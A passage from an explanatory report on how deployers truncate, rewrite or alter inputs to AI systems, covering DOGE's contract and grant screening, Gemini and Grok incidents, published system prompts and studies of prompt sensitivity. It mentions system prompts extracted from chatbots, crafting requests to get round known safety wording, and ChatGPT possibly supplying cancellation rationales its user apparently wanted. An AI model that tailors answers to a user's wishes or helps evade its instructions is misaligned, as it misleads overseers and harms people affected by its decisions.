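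| The pictures | GFPGAN and one engine, in the test by dos Santos and colleagues | A loss of 13.3 points on surveillance pictures, a gain of 8.0 on celebrity photographs |
| The measure of success | GFPGAN on those celebrity photographs | The right person came first more often (19.8% of searches, up from 11.8%), but pairs of the same person outscored pairs of different people less often (86.5%, down from 88.5%) |
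| Who chose the pictures | CFR-GAN, CodeFormer and ArcFace, in the test by Norman and Farid | A loss of 11.7 points when restoring everything, a gain of about 0.4 with the classifier and 3.3 with perfect knowledge |

The row on measures may be the most surprising, because GFPGAN improved results on one measure and worsened them on the other for the same photographs. One measure is whether the right person comes first, which depends only on that person scoring higher than everyone else in the gallery. The other compares scores across all the searches, as a fixed threshold does. GFPGAN might therefore suit a system that returns a ranked list but not one that returns every face above a threshold.

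The row on who chooses is the most relevant to police work. An examiner doesn't have perfect knowledge, usually has no tested classifier, and can't easily tell whether a search failed because the picture was poor or because the person is not in the gallery. A classifier at least makes its choice before anyone sees a name. An examiner who tries several restorations and keeps the one with the most convincing candidate adds the risk of repeated attempts.

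All four rows concern software that redraws a face, so they provide little evidence for or against the cropping, rotation and brightness correction that New York police still allow. OSAC knew of no research on how widely police use the riskier tools in investigations.

A police force could learn more from its own solved cases. It would need probe images of people whose identity it had confirmed without relying on the face search. It could search the same gallery with the original and enhanced versions of each image and count how often each version found the right person. It could then remove that person's photographs from the gallery, repeat both searches and count the wrong people each version returned. Solved cases probably have better images than unsolved ones, so the force should analyse the worst images separately.

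## Documented cases of deployers rewriting or trimming text

Deployers of language models and image generators also edit inputs. In a few cases, some or all of the text the model received later became public. The two best-documented cases come from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025.

### The first 10,000 characters of a contract

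In February 2025 Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, started work at DOGE on 17 March and wrote a screening script the next day with help from AI. ProPublica obtained the script and the contracts the script had flagged, and published its findings that June.

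The script sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice. The first pass extracted basic facts, such as the supplier and the total value. The second labeled the contract as "munchable" or not, Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes the code. Both passes used the expression text[:10000], which kept only the first 10,000 characters of the contract. According to a comment in the code, the reason was the model's token limit. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. Other OpenAI models accepted inputs more than 50 times as long.

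ProPublica equates 10,000 characters with about 2,500 words, but 2,500 is closer to the number of tokens. English words average roughly six characters, counting the space, so the model probably received about 1,700 words. If a 40-page contract had 2,500 characters on each page, the model would have received the first four pages.

One of the flagged contracts was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The first pass returned "not found" for every field. The second still labelled the contract munchable, citing a lack of evidence of direct clinical support. But according to the contract, the lifts are "critical safety devices", and the prompt included an instruction to spare the maintenance of critical medical equipment. The model might well have spared this contract if it had received the full text, though only a rerun could confirm that.

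Other mistakes had more to do with the instructions. The model flagged several internet service contracts, even though its explanation described the service correctly. Its stated reasons were that internet access was several layers removed from patient care and that VA staff could probably provide it themselves. The prompt made both grounds for cancellation without explaining how to apply them. It also listed "healthcare technology management" as munchable, although hospitals commonly use that name for medical equipment maintenance, which another line of the prompt protected.

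One part of the prompt listed corrections "based on past analysis errors", all of them instructions to flag more contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably found an earlier version not aggressive enough. His team seems to have revised the prompt only when it flagged too few contracts, like an examiner who keeps editing a probe image until the search returns somebody.

Truncation also kept some contracts from being flagged. The prompt defined any contract related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as "munchable", but the model flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that DEI was unlikely to be mentioned in the first few pages.

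The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A public database already held the correct figures, and Lavingia said that VA staff later fixed the errors.

The script's effect on the VA's decisions is harder to determine. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA says its experts and senior staff reviewed every decision, and Lavingia says nobody cancelled a contract without human review. But an internal email from before his arrival limited staff to 255 characters, about 40 words, when defending a threatened contract. If that limit still applied, the people checking the model's work had little room to correct it.

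Lavingia posted a version of the script online in late March 2025 and said Elon Musk had approved the release. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* reports that a source also gave ProPublica an internal memo and an SD card with the code and some early results. Anyone who read the posted code could have spotted a 10,000-character limit, but only the results showed what happened to the ceiling lifts. Outsiders still lacked a reliable list of cancellations to compare with the script's output. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the VA had disclosed.

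### One question about a thousand grants

In early April 2025, DOGE staff terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in the case, draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to describe how the staff selected the grants.

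NEH staff had already rated grants from the Biden years by how closely they related to DEI and other subjects that Trump's executive orders targeted. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then looked for more grants to cut among those the staff had rated "N/A". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the staff spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. The spreadsheet column that McMahon cites for this exercise has 1,162 rows.

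Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. The model therefore received only a summary that NEH staff had written for another purpose, without the methods, the scholarly case or the reviewers' assessments.

Fox asked whether projects related "at all" to DEI, and some of ChatGPT's answers are defensible under that broad test. It said yes to a project to digitise African-American newspapers from California because it preserved "underrepresented voices", which is arguably related to DEI. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not consider the project DEI, but he was applying a narrower test. Other answers fail even the broad test. ChatGPT said yes to a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that never mentioned diversity and ended in "#DEI".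 It also flagged a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's heating and cooling system, according to *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026).

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible if Fox asked the questions in one long conversation, but if each question started a new conversation, the model had no earlier requests to infer this from. The wording of the question alone could explain many of the answers.

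The AI's answers may have changed few outcomes. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, or fewer than 3%. An NEH official testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had said they were also targeting grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. So a more careful prompt might have produced better explanations for much the same list.

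McDonald checked some of the rationales, and on 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose rationale showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for the task. If he had known about the prompt, he could have objected to the whole method instead of arguing over individual grants.

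The grant recipients knew even less. The termination letter that McMahon quotes mentions the president's agenda and fiscal priorities, but neither DEI nor ChatGPT. When the recipients sued, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed any use of AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered a fuller search in December 2025. According to ACLS (2026), one of the scholarly associations that sued, the plaintiffs made the ChatGPT process public in a court filing on 6 March 2026, eleven months after the terminations.

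McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. According to the Free Speech Center, she replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She found violations of free speech and equal protection. She also held that DOGE had no legal authority to terminate the grants, a finding that did not depend on how Fox had written his prompt.

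The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The appeal was still pending in late 2026. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the equal protection question before the court.

### Image requests that a model rewrites

In the DOGE cases, staff chose the documents and wrote the questions themselves. Many image generators instead use a language model to rewrite the user's request. If someone types "a doctor reading", the language model expands it into a paragraph that specifies the doctor's appearance, the room, the light and the style, and the image model draws from that paragraph. Without the rewriting, the image model would choose the doctor's age, sex and ethnicity itself. The rewriting moves some of those choices to the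 language model and its instructions.

When OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 3 in 2023, it explained in a safety document that ChatGPT rewrote requests to improve the pictures, remove the names of public figures and specify attributes of people. Developers who used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface received the rewritten text with the picture, in a field called "revised_prompt". They could not turn the rewriting off, though OpenAI suggested wording that would reduce it. Google did let users of its Imagen models turn rewriting off, but warned in its 2025 documentation that picture quality might suffer.

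A field like this lets developers easily compare a prompt before and after revision, but their apps can discard the revised prompt and show users only the picture. The field also omits the instructions that the rewriting model followed, so developers can see what changed in one request but not the rule behind the change.

Google's Gemini chatbot became the best-known example of such a rule going wrong. In February 2024, users who asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 received some that showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers had similar results. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and it began restoring the feature that August.

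Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained the next day that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The aim was reasonable, because if a hundred users ask for a doctor and all get a white man, the generator is repeating a bias in its training pictures. But a request for a German soldier in 1943 already implies a good deal about who should appear, and a rule that varies ethnicity regardless of the request will contradict that.

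Users who questioned Gemini got replies suggesting that it added terms for ethnicity and gender to their requests. That would explain the pictures, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions can be wrong, and Raghavan referred to tuning, not rewritten prompts, in his explanation. Google did not publish the original requests with the prompts the image model received, so outsiders could not confirm which step had made the pictures wrong.

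### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had altered Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to tell it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed the usual review.

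Users noticed quickly because Grok replies in public, where they could compare many strange answers within hours. The same instruction would have been harder to detect in a private chatbot, where each user would have seen only their own odd reply. A subtler instruction might have escaped notice even on X.

xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to set up round-the-clock monitoring and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It did begin publishing them, but its statement neither named the person responsible nor included the altered text. Outsiders still depend on the company for what the instruction was and whether it was really unauthorised.

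xAI's practice of publishing Grok's system prompt was first seriously tested that July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. The published prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and readers could see xAI remove that line. But xAI mainly blamed a change to other code, which had fed old instructions to Grok for about 16 hours. A published system prompt is of limited use if other software can add instructions to it, and outsiders learned about this code from xAI's apology.

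### What published system prompts leave out

Anthropic has published dated system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. Readers can compare versions to see when the company changed its guidance on a topic. The published prompts do not apply to companies that use Claude through the API, because those companies write their own. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the published text omitted the long instructions for tools such as web search, which he had read in a leaked copy.

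OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a general description of how its models should behave, but this is not the text that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Google had a practice comparable to Anthropic's of publishing the system prompts for its main chatbot. Many of the prompts attributed to them online come from users who persuaded a chatbot to reproduce them, and these copies may be incomplete or partly invented.

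Even a complete system prompt leaves out the retrieved passages, the stored notes about the user, the earlier messages and any rewriting of the question. A reader could not, for example, reconstruct a particular GOV.UK Chat answer from its written instructions alone. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

### Why deployers rewrite, and why they keep it quiet

Deployers rewrite inputs partly because it improves results. Most people don't describe the lighting when they ask for a picture of a dog, and a model that fills in such details will probably please them more often. Rewriting can also make a system safer, for instance by removing a politician's name from a request for a fake photograph. Lavingia's reason for truncating the contracts was an input limit, though he could have split each one into parts instead of discarding everything after the first part.

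One justification for secrecy is that someone who knows the exact wording of a safety instruction can look for a request that gets round it. The VA script shows that this worry is realistic. After Lavingia posted his code, contractors wrote to him, some to make sure their contracts would survive. A contractor who had read the code could have put the words "direct patient care" on the first page of the next contract. Lavingia thought the openness was good because contractors could see how officials were thinking.

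A prompt can also have commercial value, because a company may spend months testing instructions that a competitor could quickly copy. But users have extracted many system prompts, and Anthropic and xAI publish theirs and still compete.

These arguments mostly concern public release and are weaker against disclosure to a court, a regulator or the person whose grant has just ended. Fox's prompt had no obvious commercial value, and after the terminations there was nothing left for a recipient to manipulate.

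### Wording, missing text or missing records

The faults in the inputs differ from case to case.

| Case | Change to the input | Likely source of the bad output | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA contracts | Software cut each contract at 10,000 characters | Missing text for some contracts, vague instructions for others | Posted code and a leak |
| NEH grants | Fox supplied a short description instead of the application, with a very broad question | Mainly the wording | A lawsuit |
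| Gemini pictures | Gemini apparently added descriptions of people | Added words that conflicted with the request | Strange pictures, then a company statement |
| Grok posts | Someone at xAI added an instruction | The instruction | Strange posts, then a company statement |

One way to tell whether the instructions' wording or the missing text caused a poor result is to ask whether the model would have done better with the whole document and the same instructions. It probably would have for the ceiling lifts, but probably not for the internet contracts, since the model had already identified their purpose. With the full application for the plastics history, ChatGPT would have had more text but still no definition of DEI. These judgements rest on single outputs, and a model's answers can also change with small differences in wording that nobody would expect to matter.

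Missing records kept the input from people who could have challenged it, though they did not cause any of the bad outputs. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case, an expert witness could not recall what he had asked Microsoft's chatbot. In the NEH case, Fox's spreadsheet was a good record all along, with the descriptions and ChatGPT's answers side by side. A judge could use it to examine individual grants a year later, but McDonald, who tried to save some of them, was never told how DOGE had produced the spreadsheet.

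All four cases also became public because something went visibly wrong or because somebody leaked or sued. Reporters don't cover rewriting that works well, so these cases can't show how often rewriting does harm. They also can't show how often a deployer's edit produces a plausible wrong answer, because such an answer gives users no reason to ask what the model had received.

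## How much changes of wording alter a language model's answers

DOGE's label for the ceiling-lift contract and its rationale for cutting the plastics history each came from one answer to one prompt. Nobody can tell from a single answer whether another wording would have changed the result, or whether the same prompt would have produced a different one if run again. Researchers separate the effect of wording from this variation between runs by running prompts many times.

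### Why two prompts with the same meaning can get different answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token from the exact sequence of tokens it receives. Rewording a question changes that sequence, and a typo or an extra space can change it too, since either may split a word into different tokens. The model has also learned from text in which a question phrased like an exam paper gets a different kind of reply than the same question phrased like a forum post.

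A rewording matters most when the decision was close. If it multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 1.5, a probability of 50% becomes 60%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.3%.

Answers to the same prompt can also differ by chance, because the software usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, runs can differ because of how processors divide and batch the calculations, as Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*.

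A temperature of zero also hides how close a decision was. If "yes" has a probability of 51% and "no" 49%, the answer is yes every time. A rewording that swaps the two figures changes every answer to no, although each probability has moved by only two percentage points.

### Telling wording from chance

In this invented example, a deployer asks a model whether to cancel one contract, using three wordings and running each 100 times.

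| Wording | Share of runs answering "cancel" | Variance within the wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

The average variance within a wording is 0.213. The three shares average 0.6, and the variance between them is (0.2² + 0² + 0.2²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.027. The two variances add up to 0.24, the total variance of the 300 answers. Wording therefore accounts for about 11% of the variation and chance for 89%. The contractor would probably care more that the risk of cancellation is 40% with one wording and 80% with another.

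More runs make it easier to tell a real difference from chance. With 100 runs, a share of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 40 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With five runs, the standard error is about 22 points, and the same gap could well be due to chance.

With one run per wording, researchers cannot separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. Suppose each of three wordings had a 60% chance of producing "cancel". Three answers, one per wording, would still disagree 72% of the time (1 − 0.6³ − 0.4³), and a careless researcher would wrongly attribute the disagreement to the wording.

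Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and running each prompt 100 times. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, and chance for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and chance for 34%. But five of the ten prompts did more than reword the request, for instance by giving the model a creative persona, so the 36% is not the effect of wording alone.

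### From formatting in 2023 to the models of 2025

An early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), varied only the formatting of prompts (capital letters, spacing and separators) for 53 tasks. With ten formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Formats that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

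The medians are a better guide to what a deployer would have encountered than the 76-point gap that later papers quote. These figures describe models that are now long out of date.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which date from 2025 and have since been overtaken. It altered the questions in standard benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, to the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

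| Model | Typos and split, merged or missing words | Stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the worst change in its group, so a typical change would lower the score less. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning, though the evidence for that is weak. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing, its average loss from three word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

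Romanou and colleagues also estimate that changes to the prompt account for roughly half of the variation in whether answers were correct for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. They ran each prompt only once, so these shares include chance variation and are upper limits on the effect of the changes.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found a much smaller effect on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Romanou and colleagues, however, found that MMLU was one of the benchmarks most affected by altered prompts. One reason for the difference is that Messing compared sensible wordings, without typos or stray quotation marks.

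An average score can stay the same while individual answers change. If rewording 1,000 questions turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the score is unchanged but 10% of the answers have flipped. The score may be all a company needs to choose between models, but someone whose grant depends on a single answer needs to know about the flips.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that rewording prompts did not reliably shift any of the four models tested towards or away from putting a living subject first. The prompts asked which of two things to deal with first, such as a watercolour painting left out in the rain or a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. Researchers reworded 262 of these prompts and ran each rewording four times.

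*Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) found the other extreme in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that it tested on approving requests or referring them for review. With one wording, the model wrongly approved 1.2% of the cases it should have stopped, and with two others it wrongly approved all of them. It did not do much better than chance under any wording. It referred almost everything with the first wording and approved everything with the others, so anyone who tested only the first would have thought it very safe.

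Strong models therefore seem to have become less sensitive to stray formatting and, in most tests, to sensible paraphrases. A loss of one or two points from stray punctuation is smaller than GPT-3.5's median gap of 6.4, but the tasks and changes differed, so the difference between these figures does not measure the improvement. Typos and missing words still lowered the 2025 models' scores by 6 to 9 points in the worst case, about as much as they lowered those of much smaller models.

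### The same fact in the system prompt or the user's message

A deployer can also move information between the system prompt and the user's message without rewording it much. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models which of 50 demographic groups the user belonged to. They put this either in the system prompt, with a sentence such as "You are talking to a Christian", or in the user's message, with one such as "I am a Christian". The models then wrote 200-word descriptions of all 50 groups for each kind of user, and a program scored how negative each description was.

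For each group described, the researchers measured the gap between its most and least negative descriptions across users. In five of the six models, this gap was wider on average when the information was in the system prompt. The placement made the largest difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and almost none for GPT-4o mini.

In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios about scarce resources. In a scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when the user's message identified the user as Black. When the system prompt did so instead, the model ranked them A, C, B, D and imitated African American speech in its answer. Swapping the middle two patients changes the order of only one of the six possible pairs, but it could change who gets the second organ.

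However, the comparison is seriously flawed because the system prompt also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. A model that took on a Christian or socialist viewpoint may have been following that instruction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of placement from the effect of the extra instruction. It does show how much a hidden instruction can change an answer. A fairer test would use the same words in both places and run each prompt more than once.

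### Patients who write differently

A medical study, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), used a better design for separating the effects of wording from chance. It changed patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect their treatment, then had GPT-4 and three other models answer the original and changed versions three times each. A program recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

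The researchers also measured how often advice changed when they ran the original message again, and subtracted that rate. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, for six of the nine changes.

| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice on managing at home | Extra cases wrongly advised to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
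| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

A small language model wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, and it may have occasionally altered a symptom. The capitals and extra spaces don't raise this concern because a simple program added them. The same model also classified the replies, although the researchers checked its classifications by hand.

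Overall accuracy hardly changed, presumably because other answers improved. The average alone would not have shown that some patients who should have sought care were now told to stay at home. In simulated conversations between a patient and a model, accuracy fell by about 5 to 9 points, depending on the change. The method would carry over to a current medical chatbot, but the effects may differ in size because the four models are old.

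### A full case and a patient's account of it

People's descriptions of their own symptoms vary in much more than spelling. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to act out. In one, a student suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any other source they liked.

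| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People in the control group, who mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew, did better than the chatbot users at naming a condition and about equally well at choosing what to do.

Only part of the loss came from the input. On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points below their score with the full scenario. The score fell at least another 34 points when participants left the right condition out of their final answer. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

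Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The different advice could be due to wording or to chance, and running each message 100 times would help to show which.

### Shortened and rewritten prompts

When a patient gives an incomplete account, the model must answer without information it needs, as it must when a document is truncated. The effect depends on the model and on what is missing. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) used medical exam questions and found that GPT-4o was stable across different kinds of missing information, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse without the patient's history. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so losing one may do little harm. A contract's only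 relevant sentence may be on page 30, which DOGE's script would have cut.

The same study found that GPT-4o was less accurate when the prompt included a firmly stated wrong opinion. This is a particular risk for prompt rewriting, because the software can turn a user's doubt into a statement of fact, for example by changing "could this just be stress?" to "patient with stress symptoms".

Rewriting a question can also improve a model's answers. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase questions automatically. On average, Llama 3.1 8B scored about as well on the worst paraphrase as on the original, and about 3 points higher on the best. The researchers suggest that a model's paraphrase may make a question easier by standardising its language. But GPT-5 scored nearly 6 points lower on its worst paraphrase than on the original. The researchers did not try correcting the typos before the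 model answered, which might have recovered some of the larger losses.

A larger experiment, in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), covered 120 tasks and five chat models and found potential gains from adjusting a prompt's vocabulary or grammar. The gains are only potential because a deployer has to choose the rewording before knowing which one works. Models can write alternative prompts but can't predict which will be most effective, according to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025).

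Rules of thumb are also unreliable. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that being polite to a model sometimes improved its answers and sometimes made them worse. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) is more encouraging for prompt writers. Across 132,000 prompt variations, prompts with higher average scores also had steadier scores when their style changed. The steadier prompts tended to use the subject's technical terms and give the model explicit instructions.

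### When the prompt decides a study's conclusion

Social scientists now often have a model label thousands of texts and then run statistics on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to the wrong conclusion. They gave 18 models 37 labelling tasks from published studies, with five to seven prompts for each task. In one task, the models labelled sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher could use those labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

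The team set up 2,361 comparisons of this kind and tested each with human labels and with the models' labels. They counted a model's conclusion as wrong if the human labels led to a different conclusion about whether there was a significant difference or about its direction. The best model, GPT-4o, was wrong about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about 50%.

GPT-4o's 31% is the average of two error rates. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, compared with the 5% that researchers usually accept. When the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels did not show it in 32% of cases and showed the opposite in 4%.

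These errors were most common when the result from human labels was close to the threshold for statistical significance. A second team of human labellers might also have changed the result in some of those cases. But errors remained frequent well away from the threshold.

Baumann and colleagues then asked what a dishonest researcher could achieve by picking whichever model and prompt gave the desired result. The researcher could have produced a significant effect in 94% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none, and hidden 98% of the real effects. In 68% of the comparisons with a real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt reversed its direction. With only the seven best models, the researcher could still have invented an effect in 70% of cases and hidden one in 68%.

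Their summary attributes this power to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases", which is an overstatement because the figures come from choosing among models as well as prompts. In a separate analysis, the prompt's level of detail and whether it included worked examples explained almost none of the variation in errors. That analysis did not isolate the effect of exact wording, so it remains unclear how much a researcher could achieve by paraphrasing prompts for a single good model.

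Mistakes also overlapped across the combinations of model and prompt. Seven models with at least five prompts each give 35 or more combinations, and their average false positive rate was about 27%. If their mistakes had been independent, at least one combination would almost always have produced a false positive. About four independent attempts would be enough to produce at least one false positive 70% of the time.

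### Selective prompting

Selective prompting means trying different wordings until the model gives the answer the operator wants, then reporting only that answer. This raises the chance of a false result, just as editing a probe image and searching again does. It closely resembles p-hacking in statistics, in which a researcher tries different subgroups, exclusions or variables until a result becomes significant.

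Selective prompting changes the data, because each prompt produces a new set of labels, whereas p-hacking usually changes only the analysis. A sceptic who receives only the labels can rerun every calculation and find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the sceptic has to try other prompts, which requires the original texts and the model. A researcher can also combine selective prompting with p-hacking by choosing first the labels and then the analysis.

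Trying several prompts is a legitimate way to develop a good one, but people should choose the prompt that agrees best with correct answers on a test sample, not the one that gives the conclusion they prefer. DOGE's revisions to the VA prompt were closer to choosing by preferred conclusion.

Choosing the prompt with the best test score can overstate its accuracy, even when the developer acts in good faith. If a developer tries 50 prompts on 100 test cases, the best score will be partly due to luck, so the developer should measure that prompt's accuracy again on new cases.

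### How well the remedies work

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before they begin and report the results of every registered combination. This prevents researchers from choosing a combination after seeing the results, but it doesn't prevent unintentional errors. A researcher who had committed in advance to GPT-4o and one ordinary prompt would still have reached the wrong conclusion in roughly 31% of the comparisons.

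Labelling more texts doesn't solve that problem either. Suppose a wording raises the share of texts labelled "right-wing" from a true 50% to 53%. With 100 texts, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the range around the estimate includes the true value. With 10,000 texts, the margin is about 1 point, so the range excludes the true value and the researcher can be very confident in a wrong estimate. Messing's simulations show the same pattern.

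Averaging results over several wordings reduces the error from any one wording. Messing analyzed a safety benchmark in which AI judges rate other models' replies. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Most of the benefit probably came from the extra judges. Differences between judges, including how each responded to particular replies and wordings, made up 73% of the variance, while wording had almost no consistent effect across judges.

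Using several wordings can't correct a mistake that all of them produce, and the overlap in Baumann's results suggests that such mistakes are common. It does make cherry-picking harder if the researcher chooses the wordings in advance and the finding has to hold under each one. For a decision about one person or one contract, it also shows how close the decision was. If the model answers "cancel" in 80% of runs with one wording and 40% with another, an official should not treat either result as the model's answer.

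The third remedy is to have people label a sample of the texts. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels protected against false positives, or effects that don't exist, better than 100,000 labels from a model. The human labels alone kept the false positive rate to around 10%, but adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised it to 30% to 40%.

However, small samples of human labels miss real effects. Suppose 40% of Conservative sentences and 30% of Labour ones are right-wing. With 50 human labels for each party, the standard error of the difference is about 9.5 points, so a researcher would usually fail to detect the 10-point gap. With 5,000 labels for each, the standard error is about 1 point, and the researcher would easily detect it. Even with 1,000 human labels and no model labels, Baumann and colleagues estimate the overall risk of a wrong conclusion at about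 20%.

Statistical corrections use the human sample to estimate the model's errors and adjust for them. The two methods in the study brought false positives down to the normal level, but they raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. They suit a researcher who wants to avoid announcing a false finding, but would be much less suitable for a hospital screening messages for patients who need urgent care, where missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm.

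## What courts and statutes require to be kept and disclosed

A defendant usually needs a court order to learn how police edited a picture before using it in a face search. American judges mostly encounter edited inputs when a party offers an enhanced picture or an AI system's output as evidence, and they decide whether it is reliable enough to show the jury. If prosecutors don't use a face search at trial, the dispute is instead about discovery, which covers what they must disclose to the defense. Courts can't make police hand over a picture they have deleted, so some legislatures have begun to require records of searches.

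### Handprints and a bite mark

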